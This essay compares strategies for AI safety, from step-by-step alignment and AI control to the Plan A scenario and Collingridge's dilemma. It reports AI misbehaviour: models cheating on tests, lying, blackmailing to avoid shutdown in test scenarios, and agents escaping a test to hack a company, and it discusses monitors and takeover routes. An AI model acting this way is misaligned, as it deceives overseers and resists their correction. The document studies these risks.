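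Their remedy is control, which means limiting what an agent can do and monitoring what it does, whether or not it is aligned. A year earlier they had written that doing this without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They now say that known methods would have prevented the incident, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem and needs investment. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies run themselves.

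They are also somewhat reassured that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, as one would expect if danger grows gradually. This is evidence that some warnings come early. But people know only about the incidents that agents failed to hide, so these cases are a poor guide to how well agents can hide their misbehaviour. The answer also shifts much of the burden from society to the developers, who would have to keep each new model under control before anyone outside had a chance to adapt to it.

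### The casualties of earlier transitions

Societies adapted to steam power and factories, but many people suffered first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, citing the harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality of the Industrial Revolution. If AI is a normal technology, they think harms of this kind matter far more than catastrophic ones. The dangers they list include mass surveillance, a weaker free press and heavy job losses in particular occupations.

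They answer that governments know how to deal with companies that compete by neglecting safety. Once regulation makes a company pay for the harm it causes, it no longer gains by being careless. One of their examples is the American steamboat industry, which also shows how long this can take. Exploding boilers were killing people by 1816. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and didn't set up an effective inspection system until 1852.

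Self-driving cars have so far gone better than social media. Cruise, which expanded aggressively and had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think social media has gone worse partly because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a harm than to prove that a car did. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

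They recommend stronger safety nets for people whose work disappears and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. These proposals are sensible, but the cited history gives little reason to expect governments to act on them promptly. If AI's gains take as long to arrive as electricity's did, the adjustment will last about as long as a working life, and people who lose their trade at the start could retire before they benefit.

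## The case that alignment can be solved step by step

Slow adoption can't protect anyone from a model that does harm inside the company that built it, so the case for muddling through also needs an argument about engineering. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made one in *Superalignment* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He described the "default" plan by which he expected developers to muddle through to AI far more capable than people.

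### Aschenbrenner's default plan

When Aschenbrenner wrote, developers relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's behaviour, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more common. The method works only while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. If a model wrote a million lines of code in a language it had invented, a rater couldn't check it for security holes. Aschenbrenner therefore expected RLHF to fail for models much more capable than people. A model that learned to run a business by trial and error might discover that fraud is profitable, and nobody would notice in time to penalise it.

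In his plan, developers first align models that are somewhat better than people at AI research, using several methods that each partly work. They then put millions of copies of those models to work on aligning stronger ones. OpenAI had announced a similar plan a year earlier. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes a team that gave itself four years to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

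The first stage depends on five research bets, and Aschenbrenner concedes a limit to each.

| Bet | How it would help | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judging is easier than doing | An expert can assess in hours a paper that took months to write | The advantage runs out: GPT-3 could not reliably catch bad behaviour by GPT-4 |
| AI assistants for supervisors | An assistant points out one suspicious line in a million, and a person checks it | This helps less when a model has ideas that no person understands |
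| Generalisation | A model that learns honesty on easy questions may stay honest on hard ones | Experiments closed only part of the gap between supervisor and model |
| Reading a model's internal states or written reasoning | Researchers might build a lie detector, or see a plan as the model forms it | Written reasoning may become unreadable, or may not reflect how the model reached its answer |
| Adversarial testing | Researchers plant a fault and see whether safety training removes it | In early work, some planted faults survived |

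Aschenbrenner was especially hopeful about generalisation, which he had studied himself. He and his colleagues had a small model supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman model. Researchers score such experiments by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

share recovered = (score with the small model's labels − small model's score) / (score with correct labels − small model's score).

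Suppose the small model scores 60. The large one scores 90 after training on correct answers and 75 after training on the small model's answers. In the second case it outperforms the small model and recovers half the gap between 60 and 90. But researchers need correct answers to calculate these scores, and they won't have them for problems beyond human understanding.

The second stage worried Aschenbrenner more. Once AIs did the research, he thought, models might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. Methods that had worked would stop working, and the first serious failure might be a catastrophe. The automated researchers might report that alignment was going well, and nobody would know whether to believe them. Automation might also speed up progress on capability more than on alignment, because capability is easier to measure.

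He therefore attached conditions. Developers should be ready to give alignment a large share of their computing power, demand very high confidence before each tenfold step up, and keep the models on isolated computers with weaker, trusted models monitoring them. He thought no company was on course to do this. In a footnote he called muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", though perhaps the only one available. In 2023 he had written in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that such an approach should be "Plan B or Plan E".

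Unlike most muddling through, this plan has an end goal, which is an aligned superintelligence. It leaves open the method for the final stage because later AIs are supposed to find it, so the conditions are essential. A developer who automates alignment research but won't stop when the evidence is ambiguous is following only the easier part of the plan.

### Luck and ordinary precautions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that the world might avoid an AI takeover even if it handled the problem badly, an outcome he called "success without dignity". He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent even if the field working on the problem stopped growing and discovered nothing surprising.

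Karnofsky divided the task in two. The first part was to develop AI of roughly human ability that was both powerful and safe. He thought simple precautions might be enough, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs were dangerous, while people investigated a random sample of the arguments in depth. The second part was to stop anyone else from releasing a dangerous system. By then, safe AIs might greatly outnumber unsafe ones and could help with monitoring and security. Alignment research would not have to keep up with capabilities forever, because one convincing demonstration of danger, or one alignment method that worked at any scale, might be enough.

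He compared the likely precautions to a bed net full of holes, which can still keep out many mosquitoes. The comparison supports his modest claim that disaster isn't certain. It is less useful for deciding how much risk to accept, because people can recover from malaria but might not recover from an AI disaster.

One of Karnofsky's reasons has since weakened. In early 2023, models learned mostly by imitating human text, with very little reinforcement learning, and he thought a short path from there to powerful AI looked relatively favourable. He guessed that developers would move towards riskier training, and they did, using much more reinforcement learning. This change also tested whether they could repair the faults that reinforcement learning caused.

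### A chain of slightly stronger successors

Aschenbrenner and Karnofsky both leave the path from human-level to superhuman AI vague. In the LessWrong forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, joshc (2025) breaks that path into small steps, so that no system has to align one vastly more capable than itself.

Developers might begin with agents that can do machine-learning research that would take an expert 12 months, while people can still check the work. They would ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system would build the next, and so on. Many 12-month agents could supervise a stronger agent by working together to assess one 24-month project. A weaker agent could also look up how past events turned out, ask a stronger one to forecast them without seeing the answers, and grade forecasts that it could not have made itself.

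The first agents would only have to follow instructions on research tasks like the ones in their training. They would not have to be safe with unlimited power, a stricter standard that joshc calls the "god emperor test" and thinks most people would fail. Each generation would then extend the range of tasks on which the next one could be trusted. In a year, 10,000 copies of a good researcher running at ten times human speed would do 100,000 researcher-years of work, but they would get through only ten years of work in which each result builds on the last.

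A commenter on the post objected that some alignment may be lost at each step. If alignment has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each step, and nothing repairs a loss, its chance of surviving n steps is 0.98 to the power of n. For the ten doublings from one-year tasks to thousand-year tasks, that is about 82 per cent. Halving the size of each step helps only if it cuts the risk per step by more than half. With twenty steps at a 1 per cent risk each, the chance is still about 82 per cent. It rises to about 90 per cent if the risk per step falls to 0.5 per cent.

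The calculation assumes that a flaw, once introduced, stays. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same assumption about OpenAI's plan in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), calling the plan "a large game of telephone". joshc instead expects an agent that mostly follows instructions to build one that follows them better. Unlike players in a game of telephone, developers can keep the original instructions and test every generation against them, so errors need not accumulate. This protection lasts only as long as people can interpret the tests.

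The commenter also doubted that alignment is a single quality that one generation can pass to the next. Learning to stop a model from inventing facts doesn't do much to stop it from flattering its users. If each level of capability brings a new kind of fault, experience with earlier faults may not help much. Computer security is similar in some respects, because programmers keep fixing holes while new features open others.

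Some people who favour small steps object that there may be no distinct moment for a hand-off. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that companies will already be using powerful agents widely by the time AI can do expert research on its own. It also argues that safety will probably require many imperfect layers of defence rather than one brilliant idea from an AI scientist. That would be a more ordinary kind of muddling through, in which AI helps with the research throughout and nobody waits for it to solve alignment.

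### The first attempt that has to work

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people will probably survive if they can see problems with AI and keep fixing them. He concluded that AI is most likely to kill everyone where that process breaks down, and he wanted researchers to concentrate on those cases. An early RLHF experiment shows one way it can break down. Human raters were supposed to reward a simulated hand for grasping a ball, but the hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. More ratings of the same kind would have reinforced this behavior.

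Wentworth's argument is a sensible guide to what to study, but it doesn't show that such breakdowns are likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that such a breakdown is close to unavoidable. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that researchers can learn a great deal from weak AIs, but that any AI weak enough to study safely will differ in many critical ways from the first AI powerful enough to be a point of no return. Alignment methods therefore have to work on that AI at the first attempt, because there will be no second. They say this holds whether progress is fast or slow.

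The two do not demand perfection, though people sometimes read them that way. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the difficulty he had in mind was not about provable alignment or a perfect match with human values. The online supplement accepts that a carefully designed AI could tolerate some error, but argues that developers grow today's AIs without understanding them and so can't know which errors matter. A model that behaves well 95 per cent of the time might do so for reasons that stop applying once it has more power.

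Yudkowsky and Soares's book also considers asking AI to solve alignment. On the page joshc quotes, they say that a merely human-level AI could not do it, and would say so if it were honest, and that an AI clever enough to succeed would be too dangerous to trust beforehand. joshc replies that thousands of agents, each reliable for a year's research, could together achieve what no single agent could. Another commenter doubts that those agents would be safe, because a year of valuable research requires solving unexpected problems, and an AI with that general ability could also ask why it was doing the research at all.

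Joe Rogero developed this objection in *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence of LessWrong posts from October 2025. He argues that no AI will be clever enough to solve alignment yet too weak to rebel. Instructions always contain conflicts and gaps, so a capable AI has to work out which aims should give way. An AI that spends years studying the motives of other AIs would also examine its own and discover where they differ from its developers'. Even if a safe level of ability existed, Rogero expects companies in a race to go straight past it. *The Problem* supports this expectation by arguing that evolution could enlarge the human brain only as far as the birth canal allowed, whereas a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

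Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the hypothetical plan that Rogero was criticising, and replied in the comments. He asked why the AI's aims would be misaligned to begin with. He thinks developers need to align only an AI just good enough to take over the research, and that this may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. He also thinks people can get useful work from an AI they don't trust if they control it well.

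Rogero and Greenblatt disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Rogero counts an AI as aligned only if its main aim is to discover human values and act on them. Greenblatt requires only that an AI not plot against its developers and that it really try to help, even on work they can't easily check. Greenblatt's standard is the relevant one for a hand-off, because a research assistant doesn't need a complete theory of human values. But getting an AI to really try to help is still most of the difficulty.

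Rogero also claims that companies lack the tools to change course while AIs are improving themselves. In his view, training is imprecise, and researchers can see too little of a model's workings to know whether they have removed a bad aim or only hidden it. Greenblatt accepts much of this. He says that if people hand over to seriously misaligned AIs, they are almost certainly lost, but that they can still recover before then. Both men therefore treat the hand-off as irreversible, unlike most of the steps Lindblom defended.

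### The disputed premise

The optimists' case rests on four premises.

1. Developers can find and repair alignment faults in models that are too weak to seize control.
2. By doing so, they can build a model that does good alignment research and reports its results honestly.
3. The methods that worked on that model, or better ones that it finds, will also work on a slightly stronger successor.
4. Developers can repeat this up to superintelligence without a failure that nobody can repair.

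Their opponents also start from four.

1. At some point a model will be able to seize control if it tries.
2. If it does, nobody will get to correct the mistake.
3. Everything developers know about aligning it will come from models that lacked that ability.
4. The difference is too great for those lessons to carry over reliably.

Few optimists deny the opponents' first three premises, at least if developers keep building stronger models, and many opponents could accept the optimists' first premise. The two sides disagree mainly about whether lessons from systems that can't seize control apply to systems that can.

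Good behaviour by a weak model doesn't by itself show that the model is well aligned, because a model with bad aims would also behave well if it had nothing to gain yet from acting on them. A test helps to tell the two apart only if the model with bad aims would sometimes misbehave anyway.

The optimists' best reply is that having an opportunity to take power is different from being given it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* grants that an AI early in the chain might be able to take over. But that AI would still be doing familiar research, and it would have to disobey familiar instructions to do anything else. This is a much smaller change than putting an AI in charge of an army and telling it to do what it thinks best. Rogero would reply that the opportunity is itself the change that matters, because obedience stops being the AI's best available choice. Small steps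 cannot prevent an AI from reaching that point, and can only ensure that the first model to reach it closely resembles one that people have already studied.

*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026) points out that the gap in the evidence affects every technical plan, since theorists who reason about superintelligence without running experiments have never observed one either. The author also thinks Wentworth takes the failure of trial and error too much as a given, when people can make it more likely to work. Developers could publish predictions of how the next model will behave and build up a record of being right. They could also make each model only slightly stronger than the last, and train it only after they have shown that the current one is aligned and understand why. The author admits that competition between companies and countries would have to ease considerably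 first.

### What models since 2025 have shown

Experience since 2025 supports the optimists' first premise. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, writes that he grew nervous in early 2025 as reinforcement learning expanded. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and in test scenarios most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

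Anthropic measures such faults by automated auditing. One AI sets up a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model could prevent by harming someone, and another AI judges what the target does. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. After researchers added some training examples to discourage blackmail and similar behaviour, the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there in later models. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over the same period.

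These repairs carried over from one generation to a more capable one, as the successor argument requires. Some models may behave better because they recognise a test, though Leike thinks this explains only a small part of the gain. He also says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. His team made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks that have no clear right answer, and much alignment research consists of such tasks. He hopes to get around this by having AIs try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. A reader replied that copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so repeating an experiment with them catches fewer errors than having rival laboratories check each other.

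Experts have become more optimistic, but mostly about models that are not yet superhuman. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. He believes no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so developers can fail many times and learn from it. If he is right, the opponents' first premise is false, at least for any single new model. But Leike, Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic all said that the real test is overseeing models more capable than people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger writes that most current models are pretty well aligned.

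A sceptic in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* compares such progress to building a Moon rocket out of wood and celebrating the switch from maple to oak. The comparison assumes that current methods can't solve the problem, which is the point in dispute, but it is a fair warning that a trend in audit scores doesn't show how much work is left. Alignment can also improve too slowly. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If each generation misbehaved half as often but did three times as much damage each time, the expected damage would grow by half with each generation and be more than seven times as large after five.

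The closest thing to direct evidence on whether lessons carry over is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to one limit, not tricking people into helping them, but ignored others that followed from the same values. Pachocki (2026) concludes in *An Alien Mind* that training of this kind works well on average but can fail in situations it didn't cover. This counts against the hope that a model that has learned the spirit of its instructions will apply it everywhere. It doesn't show that the lessons never carry over, since the agents did keep to one limit and were far from being able to seize control.

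OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, is still following a version of the default plan. It intends to build an automated researcher and work through the alignment problem with it. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He also says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and that nobody is likely to get one soon without help from stronger AI. He doesn't believe any developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

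## The case for choosing a destination first

A slowdown like the one Pachocki hopes for would give people more time but wouldn't settle what they should do with it. In 2024, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, argued that AI governance as a whole has this problem. They thought it needed a stated theory of victory, because without one nobody can tell which near-term measures are worth taking or whether they fit together.

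### Why near-term measures might need an end state

Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up, so Katzke and Bullock want a state in which the risk stays negligible. Their rough standard is an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the yearly risk is constant, an expected time of 300 years means about a 28 per cent chance of failure within a century, and 3,000 years means about 3 per cent, so the lower end of their range is not very safe. They also want the end state to let people choose something else later, which rules out even a stable dictatorship.

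They compare policymakers to beginners at chess, who fall into many different traps in the opening. It is often easier for beginners to learn one opening system than to learn to avoid each trap separately. The London System, for example, is an arrangement of pieces that a player can aim for without thinking much about the opponent's replies. Policymakers might similarly find it easier to work towards one secure state than to guard against every threat in turn. But the London System is reliable because people have played it many times under fixed rules, and there is no such record for AI endgames.

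The point about conflicting measures is stronger. Organisations that never say what they are aiming for may be working towards incompatible end states, and a measure against one danger may make another worse. For example, Plan A would make developers publish nearly everything about how they train frontier models, so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices. In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader who wants all AI research to stop argued for penalising researchers who share new methods. He feared that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware. A government can't judge whether a law on publishing is progress until it knows which of these futures it wants.

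The case for choosing a destination first is strongest for measures that help to reach one end state at the expense of another. Many measures don't involve this trade-off. Katzke and Bullock themselves advise people who can't choose an end state to prefer measures that serve several, such as strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't want a designed endgame, give similar advice.

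Katzke and Bullock don't choose a destination themselves. They expect a good theory of victory to specify different end states for different circumstances. That is sensible, but a theory with enough of these conditions is hard to tell apart from muddling through with some forethought. Plan A is a better test of their idea because it commits to a route.

### Plan A from inspection to handover

In the scenario, a series of alarming incidents convinces the American government that it is losing control of AI, but it fears that China will overtake it if it slows down alone. In 2029 it offers China a joint agreement. Since neither side trusts the other, the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. *Introducing Plan A* and an interview with Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describe the main steps:

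1. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They also track down existing chips, and the team estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent.
2. They move the chips to data centres that the other side's inspectors can monitor. AI development stops for about six months while they set this up.
3. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
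4. In the mid-2030s they halt at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades.
5. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch. The AIs then develop superintelligence.

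Alexander gives several reasons for not going much more slowly. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in 2026. The team estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might gain a decisive lead after a little over a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers may eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and then inspecting large data centres would no longer help.

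### What the planners would have to know

Popper, Hayek and Scott all warned against plans that require more knowledge than the planners can have. The parts of Plan A differ greatly in how much knowledge they require.

| Part of Plan A | What people must know beforehand | Could they change it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Where nearly all the chips are | Yes, though an inspector's departure might restart the race |
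| Publishing research | Very little | They could stop, but couldn't take back what they had published |
| Shared ceiling on capability | How to measure capability, and roughly where danger begins | Yes, for models not yet trained |
| Building more chips during the slowdown | How fast AI could improve itself if the agreement failed | Only by destroying valuable data centres |
| Handing control to AIs | That the AIs are aligned and will stay so | Perhaps never |

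Rules requiring inspection and publication leave the outcome open. The subtitle of *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the appeal of publication: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Kokotajlo says the plan has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, see what the other was doing, and bargain, plead or threaten if it objected. Lindblom would have called this partisan mutual adjustment. The plan requires a large commitment at the start, but the planners don't have to predict which practices will prove dangerous.

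The ceiling requires more knowledge. Kokotajlo hopes to stop at a "sweet spot", where AIs are capable enough to transform the economy and help with alignment but too weak to escape human control. There may be no such level, which is also Rogero's objection to automated alignment research. Still, governments could approach it from below, testing each new generation and waiting if the results worried them. The plan lets the halt continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. If the plan fails, Kokotajlo thinks the most likely reason is that regulators approved a dangerous AI they believed was safe, probably in the early years, when they had little experience.

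The timetable relies on weaker knowledge. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and differing intuitions about them within the team. If a secret project begun in 2029 needed only five years, it could have a decisive lead by about the time the official halt began. A consultant the team paid to criticise the scenario advised removing every date after the agreement, since nobody knows how quickly alignment research will go or what citizens will vote for. The team kept 2040 in the title, although Alexander says people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure.

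The build-up of chips is the plan's most doubtful bet. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AIs that do AI research rapidly build better AI researchers. Under Plan A the world's stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. The team estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If n is the number of tenfold increases, then

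speed-up = 5ⁿ.

An explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033, when n is 2, and about 14 hours in 2040, when n is 4.

Plan A tries to make the build-up reversible by having each country put its new data centres where its rival could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out such a strike. Nuclear deterrence gives a country a reason not to strike first, but Plan A requires it to strike when it catches its rival cheating, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, or the rival could quickly rebuild.

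Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but leans towards starting the other way round, by banning new chips and slowly improving the software. A government that found this too dangerous could allow more chips later, but it would be very reluctant to destroy chips it had already built. He concedes that improving software may be the riskier way to make AI more capable, because it could produce models whose reasoning nobody can read.

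Davidson and the Plan A team want much the same end state, an aligned superintelligence after a long slowdown, but they disagree about whether to build chips or ban them. This is a difficulty for Katzke and Bullock's argument for choosing a destination first. Agreeing on the destination doesn't settle the question about chips, because the answer depends on facts about the route that nobody knows yet.

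The handover requires the most knowledge, and mistakes made in it are the hardest to correct. People would have to judge whether AIs that understood alignment better than humans did were aligned. They would also have to decide how far those AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or work out moral questions for themselves. One of the people who wrote the plan, replying to a critic on the AI Futures Project's announcement, agreed that it may be very difficult to make AIs good enough at philosophy for this and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

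### The steam engine and central power

In a 2025 forum debate about whether muddling through could ever be safe, one participant used the Industrial Revolution to illustrate the knowledge problem, as Narayanan and Kapoor also do. Suppose somebody saw an early steam engine in 1712 and wanted to make sure that industrialisation went well. They might have imagined engines in mills, ships and trains, but not nuclear weapons, the internet, or the effect of social media on a democracy that didn't exist yet. A detailed plan for getting from the steam engine to a permanently good future would have failed, and it would probably have done harm if its designer had been powerful enough to carry out part of it.

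Jason Crawford uses the same engine to make a narrower point in *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*. An astute observer in 1712 could have correctly predicted that engines would power factories and vehicles and make horses obsolete. But engines took more than fifty years to spread widely in factories and about a century to reach transport, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. People can sometimes foresee the direction of a technology without knowing its timing, so a plan that depends on what AI might eventually do is more reliable than one that depends on when AI will do it.

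The comparison also works better against some parts of Plan A than others. Nobody in 1712 could have designed a good industrial society, but an engineer could have seen that boilers might burst and thought about how to prevent it, without knowing what would be invented later. Most of Plan A's inspection rules are of this kind, aimed at one danger that the plan treats as foreseeable. The scenario also predicts that only 8 per cent of Americans will have jobs by 2036–37, and that a citizens' dividend will rise from $25,000 a head in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These figures are much more like a forecast of the twentieth century made in 1712, but the inspections could work even if all of the figures were wrong.

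The forum participant's second objection was that central power might be the worse risk. The people who would hold such power if it were created now seemed to him cruel and unenlightened, and he thought an authoritarian future might be worse than no future at all. He supported muddling through because he saw no better option, and didn't claim it was likely to succeed. The author he was replying to agreed with much of this, and admitted he had no plan for long-term safeguards that didn't involve some muddling.

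Kokotajlo rejects the charge that Plan A concentrates power. If AI can't improve explosively, he argues, a company that is six months ahead of its rivals can't use its lead to take over the world. Other companies and countries would have time to catch up, and published training methods would make it harder for a president or chief executive to give AIs a secret agenda. This is a good answer if the alternative is an unrestrained race. But the plan would let two governments control the world's AI chips, while other countries followed rules they had little say in. In one of the team's own exercises, people solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

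Davidson worries that Plan A could lead to the same result by a different route. It would let China nearly catch up in computing power and learn the best American algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be more likely to win the race than it is now, and he thinks its victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of a global dictatorship.

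### What a plan is for if nobody follows it

When asked in the 80,000 Hours interview why people couldn't just muddle through, Kokotajlo answered that "of course we're probably going to muddle through". But he thinks success depends on how well people have prepared, as in a war, where no campaign goes exactly to plan but an army that doesn't plan will lose. The team treats its own plan as provisional. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July, and by the end of the month Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the first step. He now wanted the United States to regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same. The team also describes a complete shutdown of AI development as a serious option that "might even be better than Plan A".

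Preparation can reveal problems that are easy to miss in a written scenario. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 exercises in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with a tentative agreement on something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, governments tightly restricted computing power without requiring open research. Alignment made little progress, a new administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo's team wrote the plan and ran the games, and the players invented the events, so the results are weak evidence of how likely any of this is. They do show how governments could slow AI development and still waste the extra time.

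According to Alexander, the team also thinks of Plan A as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters should ask where the proposal leads and whether that would be at least as good as Plan A. This is a useful question, but the comparison can be unfair, because America makes only good decisions in the scenario and almost any real policy looks poor beside that. A fair test would compare Plan A with muddling through, assuming equally flawed governments in both cases.

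Alexander's other defence, that somebody should have a plan ready for a crisis, comes from the economist Milton Friedman, whose own work provides an example. In 1953, when most Western governments had agreed to keep their exchange rates fixed, he published a case for letting them float. The fixed system broke down between 1971 and 1973, and the major currencies floated. Friedman had a proposal ready, but it was hardly a blueprint, since he wanted governments to stop setting exchange rates and let traders determine them. The example supports keeping well-developed proposals at hand, but not necessarily ones that specify an end state.

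A plan can also be worth promoting when it will probably never happen. Plan A's authors put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if they do. Suppose that the chance of adoption is 10 per cent and that the risk without the plan is 60 per cent. The overall risk is then

(0.10 × 15%) + (0.90 × 60%) = 55.5%.

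On these guesses, the possibility of Plan A lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, which would justify a lot of work. But 54 of the remaining 55.5 points come from futures in which governments never adopt it, so Kokotajlo's list of nearer-term measures may matter more than the scenario itself. The list includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, hiring AI experts into government and limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research. A government could do all of these without first choosing a destination.

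## The case for planning the ability to correct

Keeping track of AI chips and protecting whistleblowers would be useful in many futures, because both help people notice a mistake and respond to it. Some writers would build a whole strategy from measures like these, leaving the end state open but deciding in advance how people will detect errors, limit the damage and reverse bad decisions.

| | Plain muddling through | Planned correction | Designed endgame |
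|---|---|---|---|
| **End state** | Open | Open | Fixed in advance |
| **What people prepare** | Little, since they respond to harms as they appear | Tests, limits, and ways to stop or go back | A stable final arrangement and the route to it |
| **When they take a risky step** | Unless somebody has shown that it does harm | Once they can undo it or contain it, or have tested it well | When the plan calls for it |
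| **What makes them change course** | A harm large enough to get attention | A warning sign they chose beforehand | Evidence that the route no longer leads to the end state |

Actual proposals mix these approaches. Plan A's inspections, for example, are a form of planned correction within a designed endgame.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why correction needs planning in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time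 these were obvious, too much else depended on cars.

Like Popper, Collingridge assumed that people will make mistakes, and he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. He wanted people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition of such a decision as one where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage quickly and at little expense. Collingridge also listed warning signs of an inflexible technology, including long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

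Flexibility usually costs extra. Suppose a country expects to need ten units of new electricity capacity. One large power station would supply all ten for £10 billion, which the government must commit at the start. Small stations cost £1.2 billion per unit, but the government can stop ordering them at any time. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost £12 billion. If the country turns out to need only half as much, they cost £6 billion. Where p is the chance of needing only half,

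expected cost of small stations = 12 − 6p,

which is below £10 billion only if p is more than a third.

Croy's main objection is that Collingridge gave no way to estimate p. Without some ability to predict errors, a developer can't tell how much flexibility is worth building in. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution. This objection defeats the strictest version of Collingridge's argument, in which early forecasts are worthless. But people are rarely that ignorant, and Croy himself thinks most technologies allow some useful prediction. He recommends that developers pursuing several designs include some that are easy to correct.

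The historical record is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that governments have often managed risks well when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, as when a new type of engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Governments have also done well with systems such as civil aviation, where engineers can build in several layers of protection and a few competent organisations run the system. They have done worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with broad, ill-defined capabilities. Advanced AI seems to present all three difficulties.

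### Making trial and error survivable

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, who had worked for Lindblom at Yale, studied how the United States handled technologies whose failures could kill thousands. They explain in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988) that trial and error works well when mistakes are bearable and clear feedback arrives promptly. When either condition is missing, they advise changing the circumstances until trial and error is safe enough to use. They found five strategies for doing this, though regulators had rarely used all five together.

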